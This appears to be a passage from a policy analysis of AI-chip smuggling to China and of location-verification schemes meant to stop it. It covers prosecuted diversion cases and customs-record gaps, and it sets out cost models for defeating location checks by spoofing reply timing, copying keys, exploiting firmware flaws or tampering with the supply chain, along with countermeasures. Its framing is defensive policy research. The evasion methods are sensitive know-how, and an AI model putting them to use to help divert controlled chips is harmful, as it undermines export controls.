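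It can apparently also continue despite considerable suspicion. US investigators had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times claim that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission.

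### How firm the two large figures are

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder has not pleaded guilty, and the sales manager is a fugitive. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that a scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China. The indictment gives sums of money, and Epoch estimated the number of chips from them by assuming that half were B200s. The only specific amount prosecutors say went to China is $510 million, about a fifth of the total, though they also say most of the buyer's servers went there.

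The Megaspeed figure is weaker because it comes from subtracting one press figure from another. Some of the 50,000 chips could have been in a warehouse, in transit, or delivered after Nvidia's count. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not say diversion had happened. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that officials said charges were not certain.

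CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to run a "comprehensive census" of its chips. If a credible census found all 50,000 chips where they should be, the total for known cases would fall from 282,000 H100e to 171,000.

The large networks' share would also shrink, though less dramatically. Without the Megaspeed chips and with only half of the alleged Super Micro total, the Super Micro case would still account for about 70% of the remaining chips. Undiscovered cases are a larger source of doubt. Big schemes are easier to find because they leave more records and attract more questions. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. If investigators find half of the chips that large schemes move but only a twentieth of the rest, the 252,000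 H100e in the two large cases would imply a total of about 500,000, and the 30,000 in the smaller cases would imply 600,000. Large networks would then account for a little under half of the smuggling instead of 89%.

Those two detection rates are invented, but similar rates are plausible. The opposite error is also possible, because a single undiscovered scheme the size of Super Micro's would be many times larger than all the small cases on Epoch's list combined.

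Most cases that came to light after Epoch's study involve organised groups, though smaller ones than the two largest. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and Super Micro employees, over 130 B300 servers (about 1,000 chips at the usual eight per server), according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). US authorities later arrested the owner of a California company over more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, that would be about 17,000 H100e, enough to rank third on Epoch's list. In November a Chinese national was charged over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. By then US prosecutors had charged 17 people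 in six investigations, according to a government statement cited in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs records can indicate smuggling without relying on prosecutions. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises this September 2026 comparison and describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

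Smugglers have much less reason to misdeclare chips when they arrive in China than when they leave Malaysia, which has required a permit to re-export high-performance American chips since July 2025. A seizure in June 2026 fits this explanation. Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers with AI chips inside, worth about $13 million, in a shipment declared as ordinary computer components. The servers were in the airport's free trade zone awaiting onward shipment, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

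The gap in the records does not translate directly into a number of chips. Two countries' figures for the same trade seldom match, even when everyone reports honestly. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong may appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia, and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

If the whole $3.2 billion were smuggled servers at the prices in the Super Micro case, it would come to about 180,000 H100e. Smuggled chips can sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, so if Chinese importers declared what they paid, the figure could be as low as 90,000. Both figures are well above the combined total of the mid-sized and small cases on Epoch's list. That supports the view that many chips took this route, but doesn't identify who sent them. Megaspeed had data centres in Malaysia, and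 some of the Super Micro servers may also have passed through the country, so adding the gap to the known cases would probably count some chips twice.

### Where the chips ended up

Much less is known about the buyers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The purchases were part of larger contracts and went through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the institutions have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

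C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, enough to buy about nine chips at the price the universities paid, or roughly one server. The total is very small next to a $3.2 billion gap in the customs records. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents named. The records are good evidence that military-linked institutions get restricted chips, but they don't show how many chips those institutions have.

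Commercial buyers are harder to trace. The 2,400 H100s in the $120 million order were for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, in a Shanghai data centre. One rack there held 72 of them, about 180 H100e. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, could trace it only after somebody had found it. Gigabyte then used the serial numbers to establish that it had legally sold the rack as a sample to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations.

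### Why 660,000 smuggled chips are not one cluster

Epoch's median of 660,000 H100e would be enough for four simultaneous training runs of Grok 4's size, at 165,000 H100s each. Its lower bound of 290,000 would be enough for nearly two. The median would still fall short of a single frontier run in mid-2026 if the frontier has kept growing at its past rate.

These comparisons treat China as one buyer, but dozens of AI developers share the supply with appliance makers and universities. If 30 buyers split the 660,000 equally, each would have 22,000 H100e, enough for a training run like Kimi K3's but only 13% of what Grok 4's took. The real split would be less equal, and one very large buyer could hold enough for a run like Grok 4's. Nobody has published figures on how the chips are distributed.

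The diverted chips are also of different types. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 83% were H100s or H200s and most of the rest were older A100s, while in 2025 they were split about evenly between the H100 generation and the newer Blackwell chips. They arrived over two years, and some would have been used to serve customers during that time. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. A buyer who gathers the chips in lots of 250 therefore gets less useful computing power than the total suggests. Matching Grok 4's training run would take 660 such lots of H100s.

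A large network can spare the buyer much of that work. If one company had received all the servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme, it would have had about 85% of what a Grok 4 run needs. Prosecutors describe several customers, so probably no single company received them all. But a company that already owns a large cluster needs far fewer servers. The 29,000 H100e that the scheme allegedly sent to China in three weeks would cover most of Alibaba's shortfall of about 35,000 at Zhangbei.

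## What it costs each kind of diverter to defeat the check

A buyer with enough diverted chips for a training run must still pass the landmark servers' check, or accept that the chips will stand out in the registry as non-reporting. The cost of fooling the check depends mostly on whether he has to repeat the work for every chip. Nobody has published a measured cost for defeating a location check, so any dollar figure for a whole attack is an assumption.

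### Attacks that cost once and attacks that cost per chip

The cost of defeating the check on N chips has two parts:

total cost = F + cN

Defeating the check costs a diverter F/N + c per chip, where F is the cost of developing the attack, N is the number of chips the diverter uses it on, and c is the cost of applying it to one chip. Suppose a firmware attack costs $50 million to develop and $1,000 a chip to apply. A buyer with 100 chips would pay about $501,000 a chip, roughly 17 times the $30,000 or so that Chinese universities have paid for each restricted Nvidia chip. A buyer with 50,000 chips would pay about $2,000 a chip, or 7% of that purchase price.

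An attack like this, which is expensive to find but cheap to apply, is a reusable attack. A per-chip attack is instead expensive to apply. For example, a laboratory might spend $5 million learning how to copy the secret key out of a chip, then have to spend another $50,000 on each chip.

| Number of chips | Reusable attack, cost per chip | Per-chip attack, cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $501,000 | $100,000 |
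| 1,000 | $51,000 | $55,000 |
| 10,000 | $6,000 | $50,500 |
| 50,000 | $2,000 | $50,100 |
| 165,000 | $1,300 | $50,000 |

With these numbers, the laboratory method is cheaper for anyone with fewer than about 920 chips. For 165,000 H100s, enough for a run of Grok 4's size, the laboratory method would cost about $8.3 billion, more than the roughly $5 billion the chips themselves would cost, while the firmware method would cost about $215 million. Needing many chips therefore deters attackers who must work on them one at a time, but it lets an attacker with a reusable method spread the cost of developing it over more chips.

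The cost per chip also has to include the chips that an attack ruins. If the work costs $1,000 per chip and ruins one chip in five, the attacker has to work on 1.25 chips for each working chip he ends up with. That is $1,250 of work plus $7,500 for a quarter of a $30,000 chip, or $8,750 in all.

Many buyers can share F, because whoever develops a reusable attack can sell it. Spread over Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, $50 million is about $76 each. A company with 200 chips could not afford the research, but it could easily afford to buy the attack. However, each customer is one more person who might reveal the attack, and a chipmaker that learns of a firmware flaw can usually fix it with an update. The developer then has to find another flaw and pay F again.

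### The timing of replies

Timing is the cheapest part of the check to attack because one network line serves every chip in a building. An owner can slow the replies, or speed them up by leasing dark fibre, which is unused optical cable that is already laid. Brass and Aarne estimate that a strand costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk. For a site with 10,000 chips, that is at most $12 per chip per month. Organised networks and private buyers could afford it, and a state's telecom companies probably own suitable cable already.

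Private fibre removes the detours and queues that slow ordinary traffic, but its signals still can't exceed the 200 km per millisecond on which the check relies. In the Tokyo example, the Osaka landmark has to accept replies that take 4.665 ms, although Osaka is only about 400 km from Tokyo. A chip up to 933 km away could match that time on a perfectly straight private line. Shanghai is about 1,370 km from Osaka, so even a perfect fibre would take 6.8 ms, and a chip there would fail. A radio or laser link could in theory cover the distance in about 4.6 ms, but that would leave less than a tenth of a millisecond to convert the signal to and from fibre. Brass and Aarne doubt that the method is feasible, given the delay from such conversions.

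Brass and Aarne conclude that a false location must usually be within several hundred kilometres of the true one to stay reliably hidden. Their evidence is a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues, in which delaying a machine's replies moved its apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection, and shorter moves were harder to detect. Repeated checks over the same line are probably not independent, so an attacker who passes once is likely to pass again. If the checks were independent, the chance of passing ten in a row would be about 5%. The experiment tested methods for locating ordinary internet machines, and nobody has repeated it on AI chips.

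The distance limit restricts which chips a buyer can use. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,000 km from the nearest part of China, so a chip registered there could not plausibly answer from Shanghai. A network that used front companies in Malaysia would need new ones closer to China, in places such as South Korea or northern Vietnam. A regulator could then add landmark servers in those places. Brass and Aarne very tentatively estimate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, which is less than a month's rent on most of the private lines they price.

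States have more options. A state could delay a chip's replies to different landmarks by different amounts, making the chip appear to be in another region. Brass and Aarne think this is feasible for a dedicated state but much harder than slowing every reply, because the state has to know where the landmarks are and keep the false position consistent. A state could also break into the landmarks. In one published analysis they cite, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would be the most exposed. With either method, the state spends most of the money and effort once, however many chips it is hiding.

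### The secret key in the chip

A copied key removes the distance limit, because a computer near the landmark can then answer for a chip on another continent.

Each chip has its own key, so extracting keys from the hardware normally means attacking each chip separately. Nvidia designed the H100's security features to protect customers who share a cloud server, not to resist an owner with laboratory equipment. Ansari thinks well-funded private groups could attempt physical attacks on selected chips with commercially available equipment, and states could go much further with the kind of specialised laboratories chipmakers use to analyse faults. But Ansari considers it "economically implausible" even for a state to probe thousands of chips individually.

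Ansari gives no cost per chip to support this, and the conclusion depends heavily on that cost. At $50,000 a chip, copying 165,000 keys would cost more than the chips. At $1,000, it would cost about $165 million, which many governments could pay. Petrie and Aarne (2025) say in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that how well a hardware attack scales depends on how often it succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. Time may matter more than money. If one machine could process one chip a day, 165,000 chips would keep about 450 machines busy for a year, and the chips would lose value while they waited.

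A firmware flaw that exposed the keys would make this attack reusable. Ansari expects commercial companies to look mainly for such flaws, because they can exploit them without opening the chip. Firmware updates only partly limit the damage. Attestation can include the software version, so a landmark server can refuse to clear a chip running old firmware. But an attacker who copied the key before the update still has it, so the chipmaker would also need to issue new keys.

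Someone could also steal keys from the organisation that runs the scheme. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends using different keys for different batches of chips when those keys authorise chips to operate, so that a thief would have to steal again for each batch. The same precaution would make sense for any master keys behind a location check.

### The design and the supply chain

Someone inside the design company, factory or packaging plant could also insert a hidden flaw into every chip of a production run before sale. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from states because it avoids having to work on individual chips. Once the flaw is in place, c is close to zero.

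Planting a weakness in the chip is the difficult part. A private buyer or smuggling network would need to corrupt engineers at Nvidia or TSMC years before it bought the chips, without knowing whether it would get any of them. Only a state is likely to have the patience and the people. Even a state would find this harder under export controls than under an arms-control agreement. Petrie and Aarne worry that treaty partners who help design the security hardware could leave weaknesses that look like ordinary mistakes. China has no such official role in designing Nvidia's chips, so its agents would have to act in secret.

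*Embedded Off-Switches* suggests that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished chips, photograph the circuits and compare them with the design. If 1% of chips have been altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If a whole production run has the flaw, one chip is enough. However, the inspectors have to recognise the flaw, and comparing chips with the design won't reveal it if the attacker changed the design itself.

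The costs of these attacks fall on different diverters:

| Weakness | Who could exploit it | When they pay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of replies | Organised networks, private buyers, states | Once per site, plus rent on the line | The false location must be close to the true one |
| Key copied from the hardware | Well-funded private buyers for a few chips, states for more | For each chip | Laboratory time and ruined chips |
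| Key exposed by a firmware flaw | Any buyer who can pay for the method, states | Once, until the chipmaker fixes the flaw | Updates and new keys |
| Design or supply chain | States | Once, before manufacture | Access to the designer or factory, and sample inspections |

The table leaves out the small-scale smuggler because his buyer must defeat the check. The cost of doing so should lower what the buyer will pay by the same amount, but a $2,000 drop would be hard to notice in a premium that can double a chip's price.

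### Fingerprints in place of keys

One response to key theft is to identify a chip by something an attacker can't copy. Tee and Happel use the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Their program makes the chip's processing units compete repeatedly to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they succeed. The order differs from chip to chip, so the record works as a fingerprint.

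A single fingerprint would be no safer than a key, because an attacker could record and replay it. Tee and Happel therefore start the program with a number called a seed, which changes the timing of the race and so the fingerprint. The chipmaker would record each chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds before sale. For each check, the landmark server would send a seed it had never used and compare the chip's answer with the record.

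The experiment used 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, or 480 runs. Eight of each ten runs formed the record, and the other two were tested against it. The closest match in the record came from the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Running the test twice and using the better match identified the right chip every time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

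*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) measured how long different parts of a chip take to reach its shared memory. Two L40s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, averaged 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but a classifier could tell them apart every time from their detailed patterns. Two chips are a very small sample, though, and they ran different driver versions, which might explain some of the difference. The pattern is also fixed, so an attacker could record and replay it.

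Both experiments are far smaller than a real scheme. A regulator checking 165,000 chips with a 98.8% success rate would get about 2,000 wrong answers per round. Taking the better of two runs might remove nearly all of these errors, but the lower end of that method's confidence interval is still consistent with about 2,500. Chips would also be harder to tell apart in a group of 165,000 than in a group of 24, since more of them would resemble one another. Tee and Happel expect that a larger scheme would need more fingerprints per chip, and they have not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, ageing or changes in temperature.

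Chip speed may be a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a signal takes only a few milliseconds to travel between cities. An owner who made the chip finish 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough for a signal to travel an extra 2,900 km and back. To keep the error below 300 km, the regulator would have to know the running time to within about 0.1%. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and name overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed) as one way to exploit it. Timing a short signed message separately wouldn't solve it, because the signature would again depend on the stored key.

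Each chip's fingerprints also have to be recorded before it leaves the factory. A daily check for five years would use 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, recording them would take nearly 12 hours per chip. Recording enough for weekly checks would take under two hours, which seems more practical for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Nobody has ruled out that an attacker could predict the fingerprints with a good enough simulation of the chip. Tee and Happel propose developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve. An attacker who had spent millions simulating one could then face a check that used another. This would turn a one-time cost into a recurring one, but the idea is still a proof of concept.

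### Evidence of tampering and resistance to it

Tamper evidence can be as simple as a broken seal, while tamper resistance makes tampering difficult. Petrie and Aarne also describe tamper-responsive enclosures, which use sensors to detect a break-in and then erase the keys or destroy the chip.

Tamper evidence is easier to build. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, though attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. An attacker would struggle to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without leaving some trace, and inspectors only need to find a few tampered chips.

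Evidence of tampering deters diverters only if someone is likely to find it and they have something to lose. An American cloud company that broke the seals on 1,000 chips would risk prosecution and the loss of its supply of new chips. The owner of a shell company can dissolve it before an inspector arrives. An openly adversarial state has already decided that discovery doesn't matter. Even a state that would rather keep its tampering secret may feel safe, because no American inspector can enter a data centre in Shanghai to examine the seals.

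The comparison with nuclear inspections, which Ansari uses to argue for tamper evidence, has a weakness. Nuclear inspectors visit declared sites with the government's consent, but diverted chips are somewhere else. An inspector can still go where the chips should be and find an empty rack or a substitute. Asking each server for a signed reply would probably have exposed the dummies allegedly staged in the Super Micro case, unless the group had also copied the keys.

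Some designs can reveal tampering without an inspector's visit. In one that Petrie and Aarne discuss, the chip derives its key from the electrical properties of the enclosure around it. Cutting into the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key, so the chip can no longer sign replies and the regulator sees that something is wrong. But the chip can still train models, so a diverter who doesn't mind being discovered has lost nothing, and he could have got the same result without tampering by never replying.

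To stop such an owner, the enclosure has to disable the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne list ways to do this, including blowing microscopic fuses throughout the chip when the sensors detect an intrusion. They also consider encrypting firmware that the chip needs to run, so that the chip stops working when the key is gone. But they note that a single employee of the chipmaker could leak the firmware, which would give the attacker what he needs to run all his chips.

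The best existing enclosures protect small devices that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 security standard, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, though researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

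An enclosure for an AI chip also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat, so it needs openings for air or liquid, or walls thin enough for the heat to pass through. Technicians also need access for repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, hardware faults and other problems interrupted the run 466 times in 54 days. A sealed box around several chips would make repairs harder, and a box that destroyed its contents by mistake would be worse. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development after the manufacturer starts work.

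### Whom the published designs are meant to stop

Researchers have proposed several standards for how much a chip's security should withstand, mostly for off-switches or AI treaties. Only some of their reasoning applies to smuggled chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, sets one of the most demanding standards, which is that verification should work even against states determined to hide violations.

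| Proposal | Attackers it considers | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| *Embedded Off-Switches* | Mainly a secret private project with about $1 billion; as an ambitious goal, a state attacking openly | Prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips |
| Ansari | Companies, well-funded private groups and states | Make evasion cost more than compliance for companies and private groups; leave detectable evidence if a state interferes |
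| Petrie and Aarne | Companies and states that fear discovery; states that break an agreement openly | Leave evidence for those who fear discovery; disable the chip if an open attacker interferes |
| Baker and colleagues | States trying to hide violations | Several independent methods, each able to detect violations |

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes a chip design meant to make attackers repeat their work on every chip. Each of its thousands of security blocks stops part of the chip from working unless the block receives regular authorisation. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If each alteration worked 99.9% of the time and any failure ruined the chip, an attacker who had to disable 5,000 blocks would succeed on fewer than one chip in 100. The blocks store no secret key that an attacker could copy from one chip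 and use on others. A logical flaw in the block design could still be exploited on every chip that uses it, so Petrie suggests putting several designs on the same chip.

Petrie allows about 40,000 transistors for each block. Ansari doubts this is enough once the designer adds protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage, and prefers an enclosure that concentrates the protection in one place. But one enclosure gives the attacker a single target. Nobody has built either design for an AI chip and let attackers try to break it, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

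An off-switch stops a chip from running, whereas a location check only indicates where the chip might be. An authority could combine them by withholding authorisation from any chip that fails its location check. The owner could then no longer evade the check by refusing to respond.

Ansari's standard for private attackers is meant for companies that break the rules to avoid the costs of licences or reporting, and that would stop if evasion cost more. It needs adjusting for diversion, because a Chinese company that can't legally buy a B300 can comply only by training on weaker chips, renting computing power or doing without. Such a company will pay for an attack as long as the diverted chips, after the smuggler's price and the cost of the attack, are worth more to it than those alternatives.

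Petrie and Aarne want the cost of circumvention to exceed the benefit "for most actors in most circumstances". They expect the size of the attacker's team to vary with the attacker's purpose. A company that cheats a domestic regulator can trust only a few employees, although the Volkswagen emissions fraud involved dozens. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and one that breaks it openly could use thousands. A state helping its companies hide smuggled chips would probably fall in the middle, because it would want to keep its suppliers abroad out of trouble.

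Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, don't expect hardware to meet their standard soon. They think chips' security features, and monitoring devices that could be attached to chips, will likely remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They would add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which don't depend on the chip. Some of these could help against diversion, because a buyer who copies 50,000 keys needs a laboratory and staff, any of whom might disclose the operation.

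Petrie's $1 billion is the only published budget among these standards, and the protection it implies depends on the size of the fleet. Spread over 10,000 chips, it is $100,000 per chip, more than three times what the universities paid. Over 165,000 chips, it is about $6,000 per chip. A buyer who had already spent $5 billion on chips for a run of Grok 4's size might well pay that, so a design that could withstand projects of only up to $1 billion would be weakest against the largest buyers.

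## How far location checks can stop smuggling networks and private buyers

A smuggling network can avoid answering a landmark server by leaving its chips disconnected. The check can still limit the network if somebody notices the missing replies and stops selling to it. How many chips get through before then depends on how fast the network ships and how long the sellers and authorities take to react. At the pace of the alleged Super Micro shipments in April and May 2025, a five-week delay would let through about 9,400 chips and a six-month delay about 49,000.

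### Why networks and private buyers are easier to stop

A network that moves tens of thousands of chips has to keep buying them. The front company in the alleged Super Micro scheme placed orders for about two years and had to stay credible to the seller throughout. A failed location check could end such purchases even if it proves nothing in court, because a manufacturer can refuse the next order on suspicion alone, as Nvidia did when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

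The people who run a network, such as the Super Micro co-founder now facing charges, also have more to lose than a state's agents working in their own country. American courts can rarely reach the Chinese company that ends up using the chips, but that company depends on later deliveries because anyone who trains large models wants each new generation of chips. It therefore suffers when its supplier loses access, even if investigators never identify it.

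Two large schemes account for about 89% of the diverted chips traced so far. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), researcher Jacob Feldgoise says that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the goal is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings so that they divert fewer chips later. He says location checks would help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive, but he calls the amount of smuggling they would deter unknowable.

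The case for location checks is weakest against a shell company that buys once and disappears. The largest shipments Grunewald describes are 10,000 chips, and a shell company that receives one of those has served its purpose before a location check can return a result. Checking the customer before the sale therefore matters more. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters use specialised platforms to search company filings for hidden links to restricted firms. CNAS (2025) recommends that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would also supply much of the data for a chip registry.

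### Chips that stop reporting

An AI chip needs nothing from a landmark server in order to train a model. Its owner can block the server's messages with an ordinary firewall and carry on working. The regulator then has an entry in the registry with no reply beside it, and no idea where the chip is. It cannot get the chip back, but it can stop the registered owner from buying more. The loss therefore depends on how long that takes:

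leakage = shipment rate × (time between checks + time to respond)

The response time runs from the first missed check until the seller stops shipping. The formula gives the worst case, in which diversion begins just after a check. If diversion begins at a random moment, the average wait for the next check is half as long.

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China in the spring of 2025. If the scheme's $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, each cost about $31,000, and $510 million bought about 16,500. Spread over April and May, that is roughly 8,200 chips a month. The table compares this rate with the scheme's two-year average and with a smaller case. In that case, according to AI Frontiers, Bloomberg reported that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

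| Alleged route | Chips per month | Lost in five weeks | Lost in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, through India | 1,300 | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| Super Micro, average for 2024 and 2025 | 3,300 | 3,800 | 20,000 |
| Super Micro, April and May 2025 | 8,200 | 9,400 | 49,000 |

Weekly checks followed by a four-week investigation would give the five-week delay. The six-month delay is close to existing practice. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS already requires one group of approved foreign data centres to report inventories twice a year, so six months could pass even if BIS acted on the day a report arrived.

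On Epoch AI's conversion, 9,400 of these chips equal about 17,000 H100e, a tenth of what a Grok 4 run needs, while 49,000 equal about 87,000 H100e, just over half. But 17,000 H100e would be enough for two runs like Kimi K3's. A five-week cycle could therefore keep one front company from supplying the largest runs without preventing smaller ones. The 9,400 figure is also too low for the busiest period, when the $510 million of servers left within about three weeks. At that pace, about 27,000 chips would get through in five weeks.

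Once checks are weekly, responding faster reduces leakage more than checking more often. If the response takes four weeks, moving from weekly to daily checks reduces leakage by only about 17%. Keeping weekly checks and cutting the response to one week reduces it by 60%. Actual responses have been much slower than four weeks. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary reportedly received large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" decision, though Nvidia says the Commerce Department had allowed them.

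A network can also set up a new front company. Suppose each front ships 8,200 chips a month for five weeks before it loses its supply, and the next takes three months to set up. The network would move about 27,000 chips a year, compared with about 99,000 if nobody interfered. If the next front is ready the same day, the check doesn't reduce the number of chips smuggled. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation, so a location check would not have much effect unless sellers treated new customers more cautiously.

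Owners could divert few chips by falsely reporting them as broken. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an owner of 10,000 chips would expect 45 failures a year. An owner who doubled that number with false reports could divert 45 chips. It would take about 175 such owners to gather the 7,900 H100s for a run like K3's in a year, and a regulator could make this harder by asking owners to return broken chips.

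### A deadline for the first report

Location verification needs a deadline for each chip's first check. That check may be delayed because a new chip can spend weeks in shipping and storage, and a data centre may wait months for its power connection. Without a deadline, a front company can always say its servers are still in their crates, and the chips never count as missing.

If the first report has a deadline, the time allowed for it replaces the time between checks in the formula. At the Super Micro rate for April and May, and with a four-week response, a 30-day deadline would let through about 16,000 chips and a 90-day deadline about 32,000. A short deadline catches diversion sooner but also flags honest buyers whose buildings are late. Exporters could reduce this problem by shipping in instalments and holding back each lot until the previous one has reported. A front company could then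 take at most the lot it has not yet installed, however quickly it wants to buy. Honest companies would get their chips more slowly, which might be a serious problem for one racing to open a large cluster.

A smuggler could also install the chips, wait until they pass one location check, and then move them. That takes time and a working data centre, and the chips would be missing at the next check.

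### Disabling chips that do not report

A disconnected chip can't receive an order to shut down, so disabling it requires an off-switch like Petrie's, with a timer on the chip that stops it when its last authorisation expires. Without the timer, a network shipping 8,200 chips a month has 99,000 working after a year. If each chip works for only one month after its last authorisation, the network never has more than about 8,200 running at once, or 14,500 H100e.

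Even that number would be enough for a run of K3's size, but the buyer would have to replace the whole cluster every month. A 100-day run that needs about 4,500 of these chips at a time, worth $140 million, would use up more than three sets. The hardware would cost about $460 million, before any attempt to defeat the timer by tampering with the chip.

Honest owners depend on the same timer. If a network fault made 1% of the chips in a 16,000-chip cluster miss a renewal, 160 would stop, and a few stopped chips can halt a tightly linked training run. A grace period protects honest owners but also lets diverted chips run longer. Anyone who stole the authorisation keys, or broke into the servers that send them, could threaten to shut down data centres in many countries. Foreign customers might also fear that the US government would use the timer in a trade dispute. Chinese regulators have already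 raised a milder form of this worry, about back doors in location checks.

Refusing the owner further sales, repairs and software updates carries much less risk, but it works only on an owner who expects to need them.

### Staged inspections

A missed location check often leads to an inspection, and an organised network can prepare for one. The Super Micro defendants allegedly filled a site with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers attached. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an editorial supporting the bill, says they used hair dryers to remove and reattach the labels. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, report that one defendant also pretended to be an assistant from the site's local law firm. Counting boxes and reading serial numbers would not have exposed any of this.

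Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check visitors and hosts against names submitted in advance, examine the labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works. Attestation is stronger evidence than a serial number because a replica lacks the real chip's secret key. An inspector doesn't need to test every machine. If a tenth of the declared chips are missing, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one.

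A replica connected to the internet could pass the signature check by forwarding the inspector's challenge to the real chip in China and returning its reply. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the server from outside networks before sending the challenge, or by using the reply time to confirm that the chip is in the building.

Signed replies could also settle arguments over chip counts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. Press figures, however, leave about 50,000 unaccounted for. A signed reply from each chip at a known site would be much harder to dispute than either account.

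Video inspections save travel but are easier to stage than site visits. Avellar and Grunewald warn that software can now generate a fake live feed, so an auditor would have to give unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack. They rate video inspections as moderately effective and site visits as highly effective.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose countering staged inspections with random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers from the registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chips and send them back, and BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock. They suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because each office would need secure storage and trained staff.

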